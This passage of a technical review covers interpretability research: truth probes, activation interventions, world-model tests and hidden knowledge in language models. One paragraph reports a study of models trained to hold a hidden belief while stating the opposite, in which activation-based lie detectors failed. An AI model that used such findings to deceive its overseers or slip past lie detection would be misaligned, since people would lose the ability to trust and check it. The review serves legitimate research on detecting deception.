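No probe can recover a fact that is in neither the model's input nor its weights, so a truth direction can't track truth alone. In a related finding, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small language models, a single direction falls further short of a full linear probe the more facts the model is unable to produce. A probe that must label every statement true or false hides missing information, because it also labels statements about which the model has none. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens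 and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories instead.

The probes might still detect common opinion instead of truth, which is harder to rule out. Tests with negated statements show that the probes don't simply detect likely wording, but everybody would accept "Paris is not in Japan" even though it is an unlikely sentence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture the overlap between truth and common belief. A better test would train a probe on plain facts and apply it to popular misconceptions, including some that the model is known to reject. Training the probe on misconceptions would undermine the test, because the probe could then learn from the labels which popular claims are wrong.

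Jayabahu's game separates truth from the expected answer. It also rules out common opinion, since nobody has an opinion about a random bit. But it doesn't establish that the model believes the bit has a certain value rather than just recording it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested belief more directly, using 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Cooney checked that each belief appeared in the model's written reasoning and carried over to new tasks, which made it less likely that the model had only learned a fixed false reply. Lie detectors based on activations had worked on models prompted to lie, and better on more capable ones, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes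 that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

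## Interventions and behavioural tests: is the information used, and does it carry over?

A truth probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. To check whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. This can show that the information affects the output for the inputs they tried. To test whether it also affects the model's behaviour in new situations, they leave the activations alone and change the situation or the task.

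### Erasing, shifting and copying

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes three common interventions. Erasing removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Every input then has the value zero along $w$, so later layers can't use that direction to tell inputs apart. Shifting adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen direction $v$:

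$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Copying, usually called activation patching, needs two inputs that differ in the property. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores an activation, and inserts all or part of it while running the model on the other input.

If an activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), erasing the direction gives (0, 4) and shifting by 2 along it gives (5, 4). If a second input's activation is (−1, 2), copying all of it gives (−1, 2), and copying only the part along the direction gives (−1, 4).

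Erasing information tests whether the model needs it, and copying information tests whether it is enough to change the output. The simpler edits to the Othello model's board representation shifted its activations, while the experiments on look-ahead in Leela copied activations from one board to another.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs the grammatical information that probes find in it. Because a single direction seldom holds everything about a property, they trained a linear probe, erased its directions, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT's last step could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

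| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after erasing | Words right, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
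| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before erasing, BERT got 94% of the words right, largely because they were visible in the input. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although probes could detect them with accuracy well above the baseline. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing lowered BERT's accuracy. Earlier studies had already questioned whether models use the information that probes find, and these results strengthened that doubt by measuring the effect of erasing it on the model's own task.

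Six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, and the contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries is better evidence. The result for grammatical relations is weak. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so erasing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and the random control did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for the other properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

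The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the words are hidden. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and when the researchers hid them, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. The random controls lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT seems to use this information slightly in the task it was trained on and not at all when the word is visible.

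A model may use a property even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way. Elazar and colleagues erased only linear information, and did so only immediately before the last step. They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Counting in a vision model

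In BERT, decodable information had little effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the reverse in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network counted perfectly from 1 to 10. It has activations for the image patches and one for an extra position, called CLS, from which it takes its answer.

Researchers ran the model on an image of two shapes and on a version with one shape removed, then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. In early layers, copying the patch for the removed shape changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In middle layers, copying the patch for the shape present in both images also changed the answer from 1 to 2. That patch evidently contained information about the total, because copying it would have made no difference if the network had recorded only that a shape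 was there.

Linear probes could barely read the total from these patches in the layers where copying them had an effect. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patches no longer had any effect. At the CLS position, probes passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying the activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the patches to the CLS position in the middle layers, and that this overwrites any activation copied there.

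The mismatch in the final layers is partly built into the network. The network doesn't use the patches after the last layer, so information in them there can't affect the answer, however accurately a probe decodes it. The mismatch in the middle layers may also be smaller than it looks, because the probe had to choose among ten totals, while copying a patch only had to shift the answer from one total to another. In images with three or four shapes, copying often moved the answer towards the right total without reaching it, which suggests the patches contain only a rough count. A probe that had to separate one shape from two might have succeeded where the probe for ten totals failed.

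The middle layers are more worrying for someone looking for hidden capabilities, because using low probe accuracy to rule out a layer would have excluded one that the network was relying on.

### Inside a truth direction

Even when an intervention confirms that a probe's direction matters, the direction may combine features that affect the output with others that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively whether statements are true. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing it changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

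To split the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how many answers changed and how far the probe's own output moved relative to its usual size:

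| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe moved its output three times as far as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. Also considering how active each feature is on real inputs helps a great deal, because a feature can align perfectly with the probe but rarely be active.

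It is less clear what the influential features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a signal for truth. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were few "False" answers to change, and removing features that simply push the model towards "True" would produce much the same pattern. The study also covers just one layer of one model.

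### When the intervention creates the effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) showed that copying an activation's component along a direction from one input to another can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records some property as +1 or −1, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second entry, which is always zero on real inputs. Two inputs that differ in this property have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and replacing one activation with the other would not affect the output.

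Now suppose a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect and finds (1, 1). Copying the first input's value along this direction into the second input turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second entry is no longer zero, so the output changes. The edit has linked an entry that the rest of the model doesn't use to a pathway that had been dormant. Because the property does determine the size of the change, the researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses this direction to represent the property.

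Comparing the effect of copying along one direction with the effect of copying the whole activation can't, by itself, separate good directions from bad ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues' example from a real language model, where copying along a misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%. Copying the entire output of the same component gave −8% on that measure, a small change the other way. However, a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than copying everything. Looking for unusually large edits wouldn't help either, because an edit along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations. The paper also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

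Interventions can also simply fail to make the intended change. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) requires that an edit change the target property completely and leave other properties alone. We can't directly observe which value a model encodes for a property, so the paper checks both requirements with further probes. These checks therefore have the same weaknesses as probing.

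A sound intervention still supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss models that refuse harmful requests. They accept that an intervention can show that changing a layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the model's mechanism for refusing or that the effect will extend to new ways of getting round the model's safeguards. Showing that the effect extends requires tests under new conditions.

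### Same state, same future

A model can produce legal moves without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

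Looking further ahead exposes the program. Two boards may allow the same next move but differ in which longer sequences they allow, because a column fills up sooner on one of them. For any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some sequence of moves separates every two states, provided the description contains no redundant states. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this result, neither of which looks inside the model:

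- **Compression:** two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other.
- **Distinction:** two histories that lead to different states should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing.

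The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step in it a probability of more than 1%.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan's streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example lists a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one model on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-ups and drop-offs, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

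All three models did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91%, 92% and 99% of the time for the three models, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

The team then added detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let it continue. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games:

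| Model | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

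The drop to 69% is worse than it looks. The training routes in that set average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of routes contain no detour. In most of the others, a single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail.

The probe results did not reveal this. The probe located the taxi in the shortest-route model about nine times out of ten, but only on the kind of route that the model normally follows. Probes on the championship version of Othello-GPT also classified over 90% of squares correctly.

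The low scores on the two tests are harder to interpret than the detour results. A model trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and a model trained on strong players' Othello games should give little to the many legal moves those players avoid. Such models can give legal continuations a probability below the 1% threshold because they predict their training data well. The compression test is also strict, since one mismatch among 30 samples counts as a failure. The random-walk model scores 1.00 when the test compares only the next turn and 0.50 when it compares whole continuations. This model still reached its destination on 97% of routes when half of its turns were replaced, so a compression score of 0.50 is compatible with very robust behaviour.

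Vafa and colleagues also found other evidence that the random-walk model's map is faulty. They sampled 6,400 of its routes and drew a map of Manhattan from them, adding a new street only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The map included streets that run in physically impossible directions and cross over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map the same way. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just random slips.

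In both Othello and taxi navigation, models trained on random sequences could handle unexpected moves, but models trained on purposeful ones could not. Random sequences include states that a sensible driver or player would avoid, so a model has to learn what is legal there. But the amount of training data may also explain the difference, since the championship Othello set was far smaller than the random one, and the random-walk taxi set was the largest of the three taxi sets.

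### Learning new tasks from the same state

The detour tests keep the original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later studied what a model carries over to a new task. Their inductive bias probe trains the whole model further, whereas a probe usually reads frozen activations.

One of their worlds is a row of five positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each symbol means a step left, a step right or no move. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on 100 sequences labelled by their end positions, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. If the model generalises by position, sequences that end at the same position should get the same prediction every time, and those that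 end at different positions should often get different ones. The method scores these two properties separately, from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

On the five positions, a transformer trained to predict legal steps scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for keeping different states apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, where the state is the whole board, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture not trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning Othello did not make the network generalise by board.

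In the same paper, however, something useful about the board did carry over. When the researchers trained both networks to report whether most discs on the board were black or white, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Across the architectures, models with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on such tasks, but for this transformer the scores don't reflect a large benefit. Random labels may be part of the reason, because they have no relation to the contents of the squares, so a network can't use information about which squares are black to predict them.

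Vafa and colleagues also looked for what the networks rely on instead when they generalise. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and every other architecture also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. The networks seem to group positions partly by what they were originally trained to predict.

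### Planetary orbits

The best-known use of the method concerns gravity. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions well. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and sun,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. On new systems its predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999.

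They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions for the remaining points were poor. On a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find out what law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples:

| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \dfrac{r\,[\,1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\,]}{1 + m_2 r}$ |
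| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five laws don't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the predictions of one further-trained model, and a search for formulas in poor predictions will fit different noise each time. The table is therefore good evidence that the model had no single correct law, but weaker evidence that it built a different law for each sample.

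The comparison also favours the simple predictor. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can hardly be inferred from the positions, and even the best possible prediction of the force from positions alone would score below 1. The researchers eased this problem by supplying two true forces for each test system. In the experiment on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass dropped out, and the predictions were still poor, so missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

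Another explanation is the way the transformer received the positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the published model. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treats each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. A linear probe on the vectors for these words recovered the coordinates with an R-squared of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that can't recover distances accurately has little chance of finding a law based on them. (Later layers might still compute better distances, since this probe looked only at the input vectors.)

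Liu and colleagues gave the transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Newton's equations require only the current position and the previous one, so the short history rules out curve-fitting but also gives the model a strong hint about the form of the law. A transformer can therefore learn gravity from orbits, but predicting orbits well doesn't ensure that it will.

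Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the size of the force at 10 of them, described only as an "outcome", and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in these models' training data, and they could state it on request. Failing the test therefore shows only that a model didn't apply the law to unlabelled numbers, not that it lacks the law.

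### What counts as a world model

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues judges by behaviour alone whether a model has recovered a world, and requires that the model can generate exactly the sequences the world allows. Li and colleagues say their approach differs from that paper's, and their criteria for a world model start from a probe. Their lookup table for tic-tac-toe would pass the compression and distinction tests without having a world model by their criteria. By contrast, the taxi model trained on shortest routes fails both tests, although a simple probe can read the taxi's position from it.

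Much of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. Both sides can accept that the taxi's position is decodable and that a detour makes the model fail. Li and colleagues deliberately use an undemanding definition, which requires a model of the current state but not of the effects of actions, whereas the tests with continuations examine where actions lead. A driver can know which corner they are on without knowing which streets lead away from it.

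Li and colleagues also accept partial world models, which explain some of a network's behaviour while rules of thumb explain the rest. Others may be local, holding only for certain kinds of input, and they suspect local ones are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. On this view, the taxi model might have a world model for shortest routes and none for detours. That description is reasonable, but it becomes meaningless if researchers can choose the range of inputs after seeing where the model fails, so they would have to declare the range beforehand, as Garg recommends for the floor.

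Nobody has shown whether the taxi model uses the position that the probe decodes. To test this, a researcher could change the encoded intersection midway through an ordinary route and check whether the next turn suits the new location. If it did, the model would meet the causal criterion of Li and colleagues on ordinary routes, and its failure after detours would show the limits of an internal map that works locally. If the turn stayed the same, the probe would be decoding a position that the model doesn't use.

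The cause of the failures is also unsettled. The results with random walks and with shorter histories suggest that much of what looked like a limit of transformers came from the training data and the input format. Separating the effects of variety and quantity would require training models on equal numbers of random and purposeful sequences. Karvonen's chess network learned the board from 16 million human games, which suggests that purposeful data can be enough when there is plenty of it.

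In Othello, edits to the network's board representation change its moves as the rules require, yet the same kind of network hardly generalises by board when it learns random labels. These results are compatible, because a network may use the board to choose moves, the task it was trained for, without relying on it when it learns something else from only 100 examples. The number of examples also matters. With 500, the transformer's score for keeping different boards apart rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for treating the same board alike fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

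## Knowledge that language models hold but do not express

Networks trained on Othello use an internal representation of the board to choose their moves, but they hardly rely on it when they learn random labels. A language model may similarly store facts in its weights that it does not express in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls these facts hidden knowledge, defines the concept and measures it in three models.

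### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and grade the reply. But the reply can change with the wording of the question, and the model may rate the right answer only just below the one it gives. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many possible answers to each question and use some method to give every answer a score. Knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher:

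$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(b)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ is the set of incorrect ones, $S$ is the score, and the bracket equals 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is close to an AUROC for a single question. When $K = 1$, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method reaches a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

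The definition compares answers to the same question because a probe that classifies unrelated statements as true or false can do well by detecting how certain the model is about each topic. Detecting this certainty doesn't help a probe choose between two answers to one question.

The study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who is married to whom, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and another language model judged which were correct. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

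The researchers tried three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would give the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third was the probability that the model would say the answer was correct when asked in a new prompt. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one, and filtered out questions that overlapped with the test facts.

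The probe beat the best external score for every model and subject. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. If the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a gap of 40% would put the probe at 70%. The best external score always came from asking the model to check the answer. For Llama, the probe's lead over the other two external scores was much larger, so when Llama checks an answer, it expresses some of the knowledge that looks hidden when it answers a question.

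### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
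| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K$ is 3/8. In the model's own check, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count toward $K$.

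The probe's ranking is perfect, but its scores are low. It gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and "Volvo" is barely ahead of "BMW Group". $K$ measures only the order, so a value of 1 doesn't mean the activations clearly mark the right answer.

A much simpler rule, preferring answers that share a word with the question, would also have scored 8 out of 8. The study compares the probe with the model's outputs but not with a predictor trained on the text of the questions and answers, the kind of baseline Garg recommends. The probe can't have learned who makes this bus from labels for other questions, but it could have learned from them what right answers tend to look like.

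### Answers that never came up

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, where no sample was correct in any wording and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. With 100 incorrect candidates, a random ranking would put the true answer first about 1% of the time, so luck can't explain much of this.

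The wording of the answers might explain some of the result. Every correct answer in the probe's training set matched the dataset's wording, as did the answers the researchers added by hand. The researchers sampled the incorrect training answers from the model at a setting that encourages unusual replies. A probe could therefore have learned to favour names worded as they are in the dataset. But the correct training answers were also the model's default replies, so a probe that had learned only which answers the model is likely to give would have ranked a never-sampled answer low.

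The practical gain was small. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the true answer was always among the candidates, the one the probe scored highest was right 32.0% of the time. The comparison leaves out the model's own check, which had been the strongest external score.

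*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test, comparing a probe with a selector that used only surface features of the text. Each chose among four finished answers to logic questions. The probe picked a correct answer in 27 of 32 cases and the selector in 24, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The sample was too small to show whether the probe was better than the selector.

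Another missing control is a probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. The model's own activations gave an advantage only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. Even there, the advantage was about 5% for factual questions, and there was none for mathematics.

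### A wrong answer and lost information

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, but the study tested only three. The researchers fitted the probe to 2,000 questions and did not fit any of the external scores to data. A predictor trained on the model's output probabilities might have closed part of the gap between the probe and those scores.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example of how comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's can mislead. A model must choose between two answers, each of which is right half the time. It always gives the first answer a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −2 when the first is right and −1 when the second is right. The first answer always scores higher, so the model always chooses it and is wrong half the time. A probe on the model's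 activations could identify the right answer in all of those errors, but the right answer can also be read from the second score.

In general, let $Y$ be the right answer. By the data-processing inequality,

$$H(Y \mid \text{choice}) \ge H(Y \mid \text{scores}) \ge H(Y \mid \text{activation})$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains for someone who sees only the model's choice, its output scores or its final activation. In the example, the three values are 1 bit, 0 and 0. The output step has lost information only if the scores leave more uncertainty than the activation does. Showing that a probe beats the model's choice is not enough.

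This affects how to read a result in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026). The prompts assign a word to a name, such as "apple" to KEY1, add filler text and a competing assignment, and then ask for the first word. In trials where Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong word from a list of about 50, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. The other three settings gave 39%, 35% and 12%.

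Karim and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to use it. Their probe shows that the answer is still decodable, but they compared the probe with the model's choice rather than with a predictor trained on the output scores. A language model typically computes tens of thousands of word scores from a few thousand activation values, so the scores usually preserve nearly everything in the final activation. The right word was in the prompt, so the result is about keeping track of a text rather than recalling stored facts. In one setting with longer filler, repeating the assignments every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

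Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the missing comparison on a similar task with Pythia-1.4B, training one predictor on the final activation and another on the scores of the candidate answers. On 193 errors, the activation predictor was right 14.0% of the time and the score predictor 18.1%, so the activation had no detectable advantage. But guessing at random among the six words in the prompt would have scored 16.7%, so both predictors were too weak for the test to show much.

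Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made a stronger case against hidden knowledge. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, in 1,200 trials, half of them with a valid conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50% because it answered "yes" every time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that it had not trained on. Most of this information was also available from the output, since the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model never answered "no". Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

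The 8-billion-parameter version's probe scored 0.989 and its output scored 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is convincing for their own task, but it does not carry over directly to the factual questions, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, and moving a threshold leaves the order unchanged. The comparable figure is the difference in ranking, which was about 1% for their 8-billion-parameter model and 14% for Llama-3-8B on facts. Checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt may be a different problem from recalling who wrote a book.

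Their results also give more reason to compare probes with a text baseline. When models had to write out conclusions, a predictor using ten visible features, such as length and format, identified a 4-billion-parameter model's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on its activations reached 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The visible features of short answers, such as the name of a spouse, reveal less about whether they are correct.

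### Facts that come out with more thought

The finding about never-sampled answers also depends on the researchers' prompts, which told the models to return only the answer and left no room for reasoning.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, on the same four subjects. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning consistently increased the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. On another set of factual questions, it nearly doubled that share for Qwen3-32B. Few of these questions need any logical steps.

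Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Using the phrase only once helped less. The content of the reasoning also mattered. A short list of related facts taken from it, with statements that gave away the answer removed, recovered most of the gain. A model may therefore still be able to produce an answer that it failed to give in many direct attempts, but nobody has shown that reasoning would recover the particular answers that the 2025 probe ranked first.

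*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) studied the same gap without probes, so it could include models whose activations are not public. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can supply the missing name or date after reading the text that precedes it in the article. It counts as knowing the fact if it can also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

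Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 25–33%. Across models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly. They suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. Their definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact but all four to count as knowing it. Still, reverse questions were harder even though the models could recognise the answer equally well in multiple-choice tests, so some of the failures are clearly failures of recall.

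Training can narrow the gap between what a model knows and what it expresses. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models to think step by step slightly improved their recall, and that reinforcement learning enabled them to recall more of their stored knowledge.

### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Nobody knows exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell why it stored a fact in one form and not another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the training data by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then trained the models further on questions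 about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model that had read each biography 1,350 times also failed. But when the training data had five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

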